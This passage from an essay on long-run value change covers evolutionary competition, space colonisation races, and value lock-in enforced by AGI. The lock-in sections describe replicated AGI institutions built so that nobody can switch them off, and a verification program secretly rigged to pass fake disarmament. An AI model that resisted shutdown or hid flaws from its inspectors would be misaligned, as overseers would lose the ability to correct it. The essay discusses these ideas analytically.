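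He also warns against confusing influence with success in this competition. A woman might make the colour purple more popular for a while, but if the habits that led her to promote it leave her with fewer successors than her rivals, eventually no one will promote it. Similarly, someone who builds a useful bridge but leaves fewer successors as a result helps civilisation now but makes people like her rarer later. A campaigner for hens who is too busy to have children could make up for it by recruiting others, as long as her recruits go on to recruit too.

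Hanson's case is stronger on how future agents will behave than on what they will want, because selection acts on behaviour. An agent who wants to fill the universe with music, and knows that she must first hold on to some of it, may behave exactly like one who wants only to expand. Hanson thinks that a simple, abstract goal will guide agents through varied conditions better than a jumble of desires. That seems plausible, but "as much music as possible in the long run" is also a simple, abstract goal. In a note added to the post, he allows that the behaviour that maximises reproduction might also serve other values, though he doubts that anyone could maintain the conditions for this for long.

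Present-day life seems to contradict this argument, since people in rich countries have small families and spend their money on holidays. Hanson argues in *This is the Dream Time* (2009) that we live in a brief and unusual period. Wealth protects people from their mistakes, so they can live long and happily while acting on values that do nothing to help them compete. Assadi adds that technology now changes too fast for selection to keep up, because a practice that succeeds under one technology has little time to spread before the next arrives. He also points out that income per person cannot grow forever if there is a limit to the wealth people can get from fixed resources. If technology and income both stop growing, competition could become as harsh as it was for most of history.

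This explains why a few comfortable centuries are weak evidence against selection. It also makes the theory hard to test, because the conditions in which it should apply are mostly in the distant past or future.

### Pleasures that do not pay

Competition might also eliminate everything people care about while intelligence and technology keep advancing. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes two ways this could happen.

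In one of them, people have uploaded their minds to computers and can rent parts of other minds. An upload who runs a business rents an arithmetic module to do her accounts, then a language module to write her letters, and finally an executive module that examines her goals and makes her decisions. Modules built to a common standard work together better, so they spread. Some uploads keep doing these things themselves, but they are less productive and are gradually outcompeted. The economy might end up consisting of specialised modules and vast assemblies of them, none of which is conscious, so it could be enormously rich without benefiting anyone.

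In the other scenario, minds remain conscious but have no time for friendship, humour, art or games. People enjoy these things because the taste for them helped their ancestors survive and reproduce, but that taste may not help in future. The fittest worker might spend every moment on repetitive work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Both scenarios depend on whether consciousness and play are useful to a competitor. Bostrom doesn't claim to know, and he gives no probability for either scenario. Human-like minds may turn out to be the most efficient, in which case they would keep most of their functions rather than outsource them. Bostrom aims to undermine confidence that evolution will keep producing better things because it has done so before, and he succeeds.

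He considers whether play might survive because future minds need to show off their abilities. Peacocks grow extravagant tails because only a healthy bird can grow one, and people may write poetry or throw parties partly for the same reason. But minds that reproduce by copying have no mates to impress, and an auditor could inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities. A bank already learns more about a borrower from his financial statements than from his expensive watch. Display can also be worthless in itself, as when Kwakiutl chiefs on the northwest coast of North America competed for prestige by publicly destroying their own wealth.

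Another objection is that people who enjoy life could own property and pay for their pleasures. In reply, Bostrom distinguishes losing what one has from becoming a smaller share of the population. If a million music lovers keep their homes while a billion joyless workers fill the rest of the solar system, the music lovers have lost nothing, but they are now only about a thousandth of the population. Bostrom still counts this as a disaster, because the workers are using resources that could have supported many more good lives. Someone who cares only about the people who actually exist might disagree.

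He also doubts that the music lovers would keep what they have. The workers, being more productive, might steal it or lobby for laws that take it away. Some of the music lovers' children might prefer work. Even if everyone wanted music lovers to exist in a million years, each person could leave others to pay for them.

Bostrom suggests that a government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds that keep their inner lives, so that both kinds of mind thrive. But a government that did this alone would fall behind. If two economies start out equal, and one grows by 5 percent a year while the other grows by 4 percent because it supports these minds, the first is about 120 times larger after 500 years. Bostrom concludes that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could control evolution. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a machine,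 or even a shared moral code that enforced itself. He concedes that creating one could increase the risk of permanent oppression.

### A race with no referee

Competition would be hardest to control in space, where a government might need years just to learn that someone had broken its laws. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) models colonists who spread by sending "seeds" from star to star, with each star going to whoever reaches it first. A colony grows for a time, then spends its resources on launching seeds, and chance determines which of them survive the trip.

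In a simplified version, let *R* be the resources a colony has when it launches, *C* the resources each seed requires, and *A* the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive the journey. The colony then founds *R* / (*CA*) new colonies on average. At the outer edge of settled space, where nearly every star is free, a line of colonies must found at least one successor per generation or it will die out. If it founds more than one, some colonists can give up part of the surplus for speed, perhaps by launching earlier. They reach the next stars first, so surpluses at the edge shrink until each colony founds just one successor on average.

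A colony there must put all its resources into launching seeds, or colonies like it will dwindle. If its star provides enough resources to launch 1,000 seeds and one in 1,000 survives, the colony founds one successor on average and so replaces itself. A colony that spends a tenth of its resources on schools and concerts launches only 900 seeds and founds an average of 0.9 successors. After 50 generations, colonies like it would be down to about half a percent of their original number.

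Hanson's model also predicts that few colonists stay behind the frontier, that most of those who do are trying to catch up, and that large regions of space contain unused resources. This makes the race look wasteful, but it also suggests that someone willing to arrive late could do a great deal with the resources left behind.

The model assumes that colonists' values vary, that colonies can act as they please, that nobody enforces property rights over empty stars, and that the race has lasted long enough for the fastest strategy to win. Hanson (2008) restated the model and also assumed that technology has almost stopped improving after a million years of research and is about equally available to everyone. The assumption of varied values matters most. If the first colonists passed on their values unchanged, selection could act only on the values they started with, and later colonists would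 be only as expansionist as the most expansionist founders.

### Three ways to stop the competition

Assadi names three conditions that could let people choose their future: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or an advantage for defenders so great that a society could safely ignore its competitors. He does not estimate how likely they are, but he gives a formula for readers who want to. If competition is bound to decide the future when all three are absent, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

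P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

Someone who put these at 50, 60 and 70 percent would get 21 percent. To get below 1 percent with three equal figures, she would have to put each below about 22 percent, which means being fairly confident that each condition won't hold. The formula assumes that humanity survives, and a 20 percent chance of extinction beforehand would reduce the 21 percent to about 17.

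A world government could ban a profitable cruelty without losing out to a rival that allowed it. Assadi notes that political units have grown from bands to cities to empires, and that a few large powers now dominate a single world economy. But no state has ever ruled the whole world, and today's international bodies have little force of their own. If the International Atomic Energy Agency finds that a country is trying to build a nuclear bomb, it can withhold help with civilian nuclear power, but it cannot send an army.

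One country might instead conquer the rest. By Assadi's figures, the industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent, and a similar acceleration could take a country from 15 percent to about 95 percent. Even that might not be enough to conquer the rest, since a country with the remaining 5 percent could have nuclear weapons.

A world government would also have to last, and even a million years is only about a thousandth of the time that Earth is likely to remain habitable. Its citizens would still be subject to selection. *On Evolved Values* points out that if a government decides who may reproduce, selection will favour people who are good at winning its approval. A world government looks like the surest way to stop competition, but also the most dangerous. Hanson fears that a government without rivals would slowly rot, and he prefers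 the risks of evolution. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan's warning that a global totalitarian state could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and that its rulers would have no example of a better way to live.

People can sometimes restrain competition without a government. In the 1970s, fishers in Alanya, Turkey, divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. They enforced the rules themselves, which was presumably easier because a fisher who found someone else in his spot knew who was cheating. Governments have also limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

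Rival powers have more trouble trusting one another. A country that wants to prove its missiles would survive an attack may have to reveal where they are. Even when nobody has secrets, promises are hard to trust. If two countries agree that one of them would have a 60 percent chance of winning a war, they might avoid fighting by giving it 60 percent of the disputed land. But the land makes that country stronger, and nothing prevents it from asking for more.

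Technology may help countries keep their agreements. They could leave large deposits with a third party and lose them if they broke a treaty, or jointly build machines to enforce it. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to prove their intentions to one another by sharing their code. Assadi doubts this because the code of systems like today's may be almost as hard to interpret as a brain. He also describes a 2015 contest in which programmers wrote honest-looking software for inspecting nuclear warheads before their destruction. The winning program secretly accepted objects that contained very little nuclear material, so a country could have used it to pretend to disarm. Two powers that built an enforcement machine together would each have to worry that the other's programmers had hidden similar flaws in it.

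Coordination may therefore work better against practices that leave visible traces, such as dismantling a star for fuel, than against the mistreatment of minds inside a sealed computer.

A society with a strong enough defence could keep its values without anyone's agreement. Farmers took over the good land on the continents, but they could not reach the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean until ships improved, so people there went on foraging. Distance may also protect societies in the far future. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe will have carried groups of galaxies so far apart that nothing can travel between them. But a society would have to hold its territory until then, and nobody knows whether advanced weapons will favour attackers or defenders.

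### Expand first, spend later

Even without any of these conditions, competition might leave values much as they were. The argument so far depends on the assumption that caring about anything except expansion slows an agent down. Assadi traces the main reply to Carl Shulman in 2012 and to Christiano, who developed it in *Why might the future be good?* in 2013. They argue that patient agents have reason to expand, whatever their values are. A woman who wants a universe full of happy people will not get one if she stops at the first star to make people happy while a rival takes all the others. She should keep claiming stars too, and start making people happy once none are left to claim.

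Her advantage over the rival, *s* in the earlier arithmetic, is then zero, so the ratio between their resources stays constant. If the people who hold a value start with 1 percent of the resources, they still have 1 percent after a thousand generations.

Shulman argued that carrying such a value would be almost no disadvantage. A probe that can build a colony needs a vast amount of technical knowledge, and an instruction to create good lives at the end would add very little to it. If the instruction slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, the probe would be a hundredth of a light-year behind after travelling 10 billion light-years. Random differences in the distances between stars would matter far more. The same handicap would be ruinous over a trillion trillion light-years, but the expansion of the universe puts galaxies beyond reach long before that.

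Hanson largely accepted this in his reply to Shulman. He agreed that patient colonists who controlled much of the original frontier could keep much of the final territory, but said they would need great foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe might be easier than finding a human who had it.

Christiano argued that selection favours patience. Patient investors earn more and eventually own more. Similarly, people who care about the government in a hundred years will use their influence to shape it, while others use theirs to win this year's election. He thought altruists had often lost in the past for two reasons. Animals, including most humans, do not plan far ahead, so those who want to help others do it straight away, while those who want power accumulate it. Parents also cannot choose their children's values. Minds that planned carefully and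 copied their values exactly would have neither problem.

In *The Future of Darwinism*, Tomasik (2013) agrees that selection may not eliminate altruism but doubts it will favour altruists. Corporations and armies plan ahead too, and a rich egoist who expects to live for a billion years has as much reason to be patient as any altruist. He expects altruism to remain a minority value. In his view, much of today's compassion comes from emotions that once had other uses, and competition may remove it. He thinks concern for the powerless is especially at risk, because powerful agents gain from cooperating with one another but not from being kind to animals.

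Tomasik's objection seems right. If selection affects all patient agents alike, it gives altruists no advantage and only preserves the starting shares, which might be poor from an altruist's point of view. The reply would then give people who care about the far future a reason to care about who sets out first and what they value.

It also fails for some values. If the quickest way to expand were to use workers in pain, the egg campaigner who wanted as little suffering as possible might use them for a while to prevent greater suffering later. The one who refused to take part in cruelty would fall behind, because she couldn't use them without betraying her values. Likewise, someone who thinks it wrong to edit minds for profit can't do it for a million years and then make up for it. Even when two agents agree about what is good, selection can favour the one who is willing to postpone that good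 or do harm in the meantime.

Waiting also works only if it eventually ends. If attackers can always take a star from owners who relax, a colonist who has finished expanding must spend everything on weapons and never gets to hold the concerts. Someone who values her own leisure or friendships has a similar problem, because she cannot enjoy them if she works until she dies.

A civilisation that expands first and acts on its values later also has to preserve those values in the meantime. If one lineage in 10,000 permanently forgets the purpose of the expansion in each generation, only about 37 percent will still know it after 10,000 generations. Computers can correct copying errors so well that a much lower rate seems possible. But Bostrom points out that minds also change as they learn, gain new abilities and influence one another, and that a civilisation could prevent all such changes only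 by becoming completely static. After thousands of generations of expanding, minds might well come to like expansion for its own sake.

The reply is strongest for machines with fixed long-term goals in a race that ends, and much weaker for today's people and organisations. An agent that will one day stop competing and spend its resources may also be hard to distinguish from one that never will.

### When selection is too weak

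In recent years Hanson has worried that selection on cultures has become too weak to keep them healthy, which is nearly the opposite danger. When a thousand villages each have their own customs, a village that adopts a custom leading to hunger or childlessness shrinks while its neighbours grow, and people copy the neighbours. The custom disappears even if nobody understands what was wrong with it. If the villages merge into one culture that is rich enough to survive its mistakes, it has no healthier neighbours to copy and no urgent reason to change. Its values can then drift in a harmful direction for a long time.

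Hanson thinks this is happening to the modern world. He believes that the number of distinct cultures has fallen, that famine and war now eliminate fewer of them, and that their values change faster. His main example of a harmful result is low fertility. Keeping a population steady takes about 2.1 children per woman, so at an average of 1.4, each generation is about a third smaller than the last.

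Hanson expects selection to return eventually. In *Staying Like Foragers*, he predicts that our civilisation will probably fall, and that descendants of groups like today's Amish and Haredim (strictly Orthodox Jews) could build its replacements. Both groups have large families and keep some distance from the surrounding culture. He thinks there is a chance to save much of what we have now, but only through substantial compromise. So drift and selection might alternate, with drift weakening one set of values until selection replaces it with another.

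Hanson's argument requires cultures to be merging, but recent evidence shows that countries have moved further apart on most of the moral questions that the World Values Survey repeated. He could reply that small families have still spread almost everywhere, and that a few shared habits are enough to cause the harm he describes. Moral argument theory, if right, also challenges his account, because it implies that opinion does not drift at random. That would not reassure Hanson, since people can adopt a persuasive opinion that does not help them to reproduce.

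The word "harmful" is also ambiguous, since what harms a culture's chances of lasting may not harm its people. Low fertility makes a culture less likely to last, but many of the people in it chose small families and are glad they did. Someone who values their freedom to choose need not think the culture was wrong to give it to them, but she has reason to worry if the culture that replaces hers will take it away.

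The weakest part of the forecast is probably its timescale. North America had about 400,000 Amish in 2024, and their numbers have been doubling roughly every twenty years. If that continued, and almost none of them left, they would match the present population of the United States in about 195 years. One reader of Hanson's blog objected that falling fertility works too slowly to matter much if advanced AI arrives first, and noted that Hanson used to begin such forecasts by assuming that it would not. The objection has become stronger as AI has improved. If machines did most of the work and could copy themselves in seconds, competition would move too fast for human family size to matter much, and the values the machines' makers gave them could matter more than anything the Amish teach their children.

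## Whether today's values could be made permanent

Nobody has yet found a way to pass on values exactly. A king's heir may want different things despite his education, and later judges will interpret the principles in a constitution in their own way. But if a machine could keep carrying out someone's wishes after her death, her values might long outlast the conditions that gave rise to them.

In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay published by the research group Forethought, MacAskill argues that people could gain this power within our lifetimes. He is replying to the view that, apart from preventing extinction, nothing we do now will predictably affect the very distant future.

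MacAskill is wary of the word "lock-in" because it suggests a state that nobody can leave. He worries more about rulers who could change course but never want to. He also includes events that determine the eventual outcome without fixing the path to it. For example, if the United States rather than China came to dominate the world, its government might later change beyond recognition, but who won might still affect the far future. In a note in Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, he adds that the word caused a lot of confusion while he was drafting it.

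### Laws that machines enforce

Suppose the people who campaigned for hens later get the most powerful government on Earth to make it illegal to let any mind suffer to save money. A later government could repeal the law, or courts could interpret it away. To prevent this, the first government could follow the steps MacAskill sets out. It would build an AGI that understands the law and has the goal of enforcing it, and give it enough power to do so, perhaps by making every police and military robot obey the law and refer doubtful cases to the AGI. It would store copies of the AGI in many places so that no single attack could destroy them all. Because the machines that do the daily work would learn and change, the government would regularly start up an original copy to check whether they still had the goal they began with. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon and question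 the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

The scheme preserves the law together with its makers' understanding of it. One country could adopt it at home, and two could use it to enforce a treaty if each could verify that the other's machines would obey. But if the engineers gave the AGI a slightly different goal from the one they intended, the copies would preserve the mistake. The scheme would also fail if anyone could still switch the machines off. Under a treaty, the machines might also contain hidden flaws, like those in the contest to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads. MacAskill hopes that researchers will learn to read an AI system's goals from its internal workings, but until they do, neither side would have much reason to trust the other.

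### Rulers, successors and edited minds

Death has always limited how long one person's values can dominate. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had uploaded his mind in the 1950s and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if no outsiders interfered. That seems doubtful, because copies diverge, as Ada's did, and each copy of Stalin might have wanted to be in charge. A ruler who lived indefinitely could also change her mind about what she values.

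She could deal with the first problem by editing herself. A zealot might make himself permanently certain that his religion is true, and a party member might make his loyalty irrevocable to show how deep it was. MacAskill thinks social pressure could lead ordinary people to edit themselves too, for instance so that they permanently abhor views their community finds unacceptable. No evidence or argument could undo such an edit, but somebody else who controlled the hardware could reverse it with a second edit. The edits would affect the far future only if the people who made them kept power for a very long time.

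People who did not want to live forever could instead choose the values of those who replaced them. A dictator who designed his subjects to approve of him would not need to spy on them. A free society could make its values permanent in the same way without meaning to. MacAskill cites the saying, based on a remark by the physicist Max Planck, that science advances one funeral at a time, because young scientists accept ideas that old ones resist. If moral progress works like this, and people design children who share their opinions, the norms of the first generation able to do so might last. But designers would make mistakes, and parents who disagreed with one another would pass on their disagreements. Some parents might also prefer children who made up their own minds.

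### Power and territory

Competition between countries has overthrown many value systems, so a power without rivals could keep its values for much longer. MacAskill thinks AI could produce such a power. If AI systems rapidly designed better AI systems, a country with a small lead could soon be far ahead of everyone else. It could then preserve whatever its rulers valued, unless they changed their minds or gave their power away. A dictator might never change his mind or give up power, because he would never have to listen to anyone who disagreed with him. MacAskill adds that the people most likely to become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic or narcissistic.

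Space settlement might allow several value systems to last side by side. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi argue that a settled star system may be far easier to defend than to capture. An attacker would have to hit targets light-years away, while defenders could surround themselves with dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If so, whoever reached a star first could keep it. Auctioning the stars instead would favour whoever was richest at the time. The stars could also be divided early, because MacAskill estimates that the sun probably gives off enough energy in minutes or hours to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy and to other galaxies.

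A defensible border protects ownership directly but values only indirectly. It keeps out armies, but the settlers' grandchildren may still disagree with the settlers, and owners can sell their stars or give them away. Defenders could also lose their advantage, as they did when people invented ways past castles and trenches. MacAskill replies that invention may eventually stop, because a civilisation that had discovered every possible technology would face no new weapons. Nobody knows how long it would take to reach that point, and reaching it would help only if the last weapons invented favoured defenders.

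### Copying values without error

Holden Karnofsky considers lock-in one of the weakest parts of his argument that this could be the most important century in history. In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), he called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". No in-depth technical report supported it, though he could point to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. The following year, Riedel, Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman argued more fully in *AGI and Lock-in* that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a detailed specification of almost any values, and to run institutions that would competently pursue them for millions and perhaps trillions of years.

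The argument starts from the fact that computers can store information almost perfectly. Suppose each stored copy of an AGI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being corrupted each year, and caretakers compare the copies annually and repair any that differ from the majority. With three copies, the chance that at least two are corrupted in the same year is about three in a million. With eleven, the chance that at least six are is less than one in a quadrillion. Adding copies reduces the risk this much only if they fail independently. A war or a deliberate attack might hit every site at once, which is a reason to keep the sites far apart.

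Stored values have no effect unless some system applies them, including to cases that their makers never imagined. A written rule would soon become ambiguous. An AGI that understood what the makers meant, or an emulation of one of them, could try to judge new cases as the makers would have. The institution could keep the original AGI or emulation switched off most of the time so that it did not change, and consult it when the working systems disagreed.

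Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think lock-in would be feasible if people can build AGI and give it the goals they intend, and if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution and give it the means to defend itself. They do not claim that the powers would agree, and they say much less about what a small group could achieve against everyone else's wishes.

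### Lock-in escape velocity

Even a very stable institution will eventually fail if its risk of failure stays the same. The figures that follow are illustrations, since nobody has measured such risks. Suppose that in every century there is a 10 percent chance that someone overthrows a value system. It survives 100 centuries with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003 percent. Now suppose the chance starts at 10 percent but halves every century, because the rulers use each century to make the next one safer. The probability that the value system survives indefinitely is

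0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × …

which comes to about 81 percent. Nearly all the danger falls in the first five centuries. Even if the risk started at 50 percent, the value system would still have a 29 percent chance of lasting forever.

MacAskill describes how a government might move from a constant risk of losing power to a falling one. Its leaders secure power for ten years and use that time to secure another twenty, during which they secure another forty. Leaders who can keep doing this have reached what he calls "lock-in escape velocity". They might reach it before anyone has built the machines that would make their rule permanent.

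His example doesn't quite guarantee permanence, because he says only that the leaders "very probably" keep power in each period. If each period were twice as long as the last but carried the same 10 percent risk, the regime would have a 35 percent chance of surviving the first ten periods, which cover about 10,000 years, and a 12 percent chance of surviving the first twenty, which cover about ten million. Its chance of lasting forever would still be zero. For that chance to be above zero, the risk would have to shrink fast enough from one period to the next that the risks add up to a finite total.

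A single danger that stopped shrinking would be enough to prevent a value system from becoming permanent. If the risk of its ending halved every century until it reached one in 10,000 per century and then stayed there, the value system would have about a 30 percent chance of lasting a million years and a 0.004 percent chance of lasting ten million. A sceptic about permanence therefore only has to find one danger, even a small one, that the rulers cannot keep reducing.

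History provides only limited evidence about whether values could be made permanent. In his 2022 book, MacAskill says that institutions often show "early plasticity, later rigidity", a claim that *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, calls contentious. The US Constitution partly supports both views. Americans had added ten amendments by 1791, but after 1804 they went sixty-one years without another. Then, at the end of the Civil War, they passed three in five years, including the one that abolished slavery. MacAskill thinks the founders' liberal values might still last extremely long if the United States wins the race to build the most advanced AI and then builds machines that enforce those values.

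People have tried to entrench their values before. MacAskill's examples include Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350. But other attempts on his list failed quickly. Mary I burned Protestants in England to restore Catholicism, and within a few years Elizabeth I had outlawed the Catholic Mass. The Khmer Rouge abolished religion in Cambodia and lost power in less than four years. These cases are good evidence that rulers would use the machines if they had them, but they provide little evidence about whether the machines would work.

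### Hanson's objections

Hanson (2022), in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, objected that the version of the argument in MacAskill's book mixes up two processes. In one, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and prevents any deviation. In the other, selection makes the fittest values the most common without anyone imposing them.

He argues that immortality is not enough for either a takeover or stable values. Until recently people thought that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete, yet no single bacterium has taken over. Firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive all their members, but they often change what they value. Software does not age as organisms do, but it "consistently rots".

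Most of these examples lack a feature of MacAskill's later scheme, the ability to revive the founders to overrule their successors. A city, for instance, changes partly because new people run it, and nobody can bring its founders back. Software is the more troubling case. A program saved in 1995 may be identical today but fail to run on a new computer because everything around it has changed. The AGI that enforces the law on suffering might likewise preserve its makers' exact understanding even though it no longer fits the world.

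Hanson sees only one scenario in the book that might lead to permanent control. In that scenario, which he calls "foom", a single AI quickly becomes more capable than all of humanity. He doubts this will happen. The 2025 essay depends less on this scenario, since a coalition of allies, or rivals who signed a treaty, could set up the machines. But it still assumes that AI is likely to cause explosive technological growth. In *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of the essay, MacAskill puts the chance that an intelligence explosion starts within ten years at more than one in three. He also says he isn't very confident that the mechanisms he describes will arrive.

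If several immortal institutions with conflicting values fought, selection would begin again unless one of Assadi's three conditions held: a world government, strong coordination or a strong defence. Distance makes defence easier but enforcement harder, because any enforcement machines a government sent with distant settlers would have to keep working as intended without supervision.

Hanson adds that even a power that ruled Earth's civilisation for a very long time would have to compete with expanding aliens in roughly a billion years, so its control would not really last forever. MacAskill has reason to take this possibility seriously, since he thinks there is about a 50 percent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe if life on Earth disappeared. But for someone deciding what to do today, values that lasted a billion years would be permanent enough.

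### Change from within

One reader of *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of MacAskill and Assadi's paper, pointed out that an AGI could keep its goals and still come to act very differently. It would presumably keep gathering evidence, which could dramatically change its view of how to reach those goals. New experience might also alter the concepts that define the goals, so that the same words came to stand for different values.

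The law against making minds suffer shows how this might happen. Suppose its makers had only animals and digital people in mind. Centuries later, the AGI learns that the software that controls the weather meets every condition it has used to recognise suffering. It can apply the law to that software, which might require enormous sacrifices, or decide that its idea of suffering was wrong. Either way, it will believe it is following the law. After a million years of such decisions, the law might require things that would have astonished the people who wrote it.

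Asking the original copy would help only to a point. The original has not learned what its successors know, so it may not understand the question. If they teach it, it may change as they did. The same reader noted that rational agents sometimes have reasons to act at random, as a guard does when he varies his patrols so that thieves cannot predict them. Over a very long time, such random choices could add up and end the lock-in. Changes in meaning look like the more serious problem, and the danger they pose could be one that never falls to zero as long as the machines keep learning.

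### Language models and present opinion

Today's values might also last, in a milder way, without a ruler to enforce them. Language models learn from what people have already written, and many people now ask them for advice. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models' answers to 1,498 questions from American opinion polls with the answers of 60 groups in the population. None of the models closely matched the public. Training with human feedback, which companies use to make models more helpful, had also made some models' opinions less varied. One of these models almost always approved of President Biden, although Americans were divided about him.

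*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), by Tianyi Qiu and colleagues, examines whether language models could entrench the beliefs they learn. It describes a loop in which a model learns people's beliefs, repeats them to its users, and then learns again from what those users write. Suppose, for example, that 60 people in 100 think fish feel no pain, and a model trained on the writing of all 100 gives that view as its answer. Ten of the other 40 accept the answer. The next model is trained on the writing of a population in which 70 people hold the view, so its answer sounds more certain. People treat this answer as new evidence, although it mostly repeats their own opinion.

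Qiu and colleagues modelled this loop mathematically, simulated it with language models acting as users, and studied a public collection of about a million conversations between volunteers and ChatGPT. They found that the diversity of ideas in the conversations dropped suddenly after the release of new versions and stayed lower. This fits the hypothesis, but the drop could also have occurred because the new versions wrote in a narrower style or because people used them for different tasks. The conversations cover only about a year and are an indirect measure of what the volunteers believed.

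Maurice Jakesch and colleagues had already tested one step of the loop, from model to user. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), they asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Those given a writing assistant that favoured one side argued more for that side, and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned the same way. The experiment covered one topic in a single session, and the effect may not have lasted.

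It also shows that models can change people's opinions, which is different from freezing them. A model that gave people good arguments they had never heard could speed up moral change, as moral argument theory would predict. Companies also replace their models often and deliberately adjust how they respond, so today's models are unlikely to freeze opinion by themselves. The danger would be greater if nearly everyone got advice from a few companies' models, and those companies trained each new model to agree with the last.

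Researchers could instead try to build models that track moral change. For *ProgressGym* (2024), Qiu and other researchers trained 18 models on texts from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century to test whether an AI system could track changes in morality and predict later ones. But surviving texts from earlier centuries come mostly from a literate minority. And a system that correctly predicted the rise of fascism would do well on such a test without improving anyone's morality.

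### Permanent values and permanent mistakes

Making today's values permanent would make them matter far more, whether or not they were right. English lawmakers in 1700 might have made the slave trade permanent if they had had MacAskill's machines. Most people today eat eggs and meat from farms that the egg campaigner considers cruel, so she would probably see a permanent settlement based on majority opinion as a disaster.

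It would also change which efforts to influence values were worth making. If a small group were about to make its values permanent, the pass-through from persuading one of its members could be close to one, while that from persuading an ordinary voter might be close to zero, unless voters could influence the group. After the lock-in, persuading either would probably achieve little.

Leaving values open has dangers too. As MacAskill points out, a liberal who refuses to entrench her values accepts some risk that fascists will take over later, and fascists can reason the same way about liberals. Each side may think it reckless not to entrench its values first, even if both would prefer that nobody did.

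Safety can also provide a reason for permanence. MacAskill and Assadi imagine that terrorists could use biological weapons to kill everyone, and that a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero. The same government would permanently increase authoritarian control and reduce moral diversity, which would make the future 5 percent less valuable at every later time. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if people do avoid it. The subscript *g* stands for forming the government and *b* for not forming it. The government then changes the expected value of the future by

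(*P*_g − *P*_b)*K*_b + *P*_g(*K*_g − *K*_b).

If the value without the government is 100, this is 0.01 × 100 + 1 × (95 − 100), or −4. On these figures, the world would be safer but worse overall. MacAskill and Assadi use this example to argue against "Maxipok", Bostrom's rule of thumb that people who want to do the most good should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, which means extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

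One commenter on *Against Maxipok* suggests that the example is atypical. The commenter thinks most lock-ins that moved civilisation away from the best outcomes would leave it with less than a tenth of the value it could otherwise have had. These lock-ins would count as existential catastrophes, so preventing them would already be a priority under Maxipok. This is plausible for a cruel dictatorship but less so for a division of space in which good and bad societies each get half of the stars, as the commenter concedes. Another reader argued that rival governments might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent.

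How much these cases matter depends on how likely lock-in is. MacAskill and Assadi think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction. In his 2025 essay, MacAskill also expects the variance in the value of the future (how widely the possible outcomes differ) to fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than extinction or AI takeover. He bases these estimates on personal judgment rather than a model.

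In his 2022 book, MacAskill accepted that people may have to make some institutions permanent to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, a problem he called the "lock-in paradox." Ideally, he would like a long period of safety in which people can debate what a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. Hanson replies that any power strong enough to protect such a debate, or to limit competition between nations, might itself make values permanent. He guesses that values would converge much faster under such a power than through competition.

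Hanson's worry is reasonable, because the officials who ran the debate could use every mechanism described above to keep themselves in charge. Time limits on laws might restrain them. MacAskill and Assadi suggest requiring explicit reauthorisation of major international laws and treaties, especially those on digital minds and space. But a government that had already reached escape velocity could reauthorise these laws and treaties by itself.

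## Whether reflection would lead later people to share our values

MacAskill's long debate about what a good society would be is more likely to end well if people tend to agree once they have thought for long enough. If they do, later people may differ from us mainly in knowing more, and the egg campaigner could hope that they will hold the values she would hold if she knew what they know.

Some moral disputes end when people learn the facts. In the seventeenth century, courts in Europe and New England executed people for harming their neighbours by witchcraft. Judges today still punish people who harm their neighbours, but they don't believe in witches. Similarly, a farmer who thinks hens don't mind cages might change his mind about using them if he learned that they do. But another farmer might accept every fact about hens and still not care. Something other than facts would have to change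 his mind before he agreed with people who campaign against cages.

### Moral truths that anyone could find

Moral realists think there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone believes about them. If so, the second farmer is making a mistake, and he might discover it by thinking harder. The best-known recent version of this hope comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagined a man who cares about his own pain in the usual way, except that he doesn't care about pain he will feel on any future Tuesday. The man would choose agony on Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. He knows how much the agony will hurt, so his mistake isn't about the facts. Parfit concluded that some desires are irrational in themselves, and most people who consider the case agree that this one is.

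Parfit thought it was too early to rule out that people would one day agree about ethics as mathematicians do, because few had studied it without relying on religion until recently. In *On What Matters* (2011), he argued that the best versions of three rival moral theories condemn the same acts. He predicted that people who knew all the relevant facts, understood the arguments and were free of distorting influences would have similar moral beliefs. In a reply printed in the book, the philosopher Susan Wolf doubted that the theories converge on a single morality.

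Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is an easy case for the prediction that people would come to agree, because nobody has his preference and nobody gains from it. People have cared little about hens for thousands of years, however, and farmers save money by not caring. Parfit could call this financial incentive a distorting influence, but then his prediction concerns conditions that may never exist.

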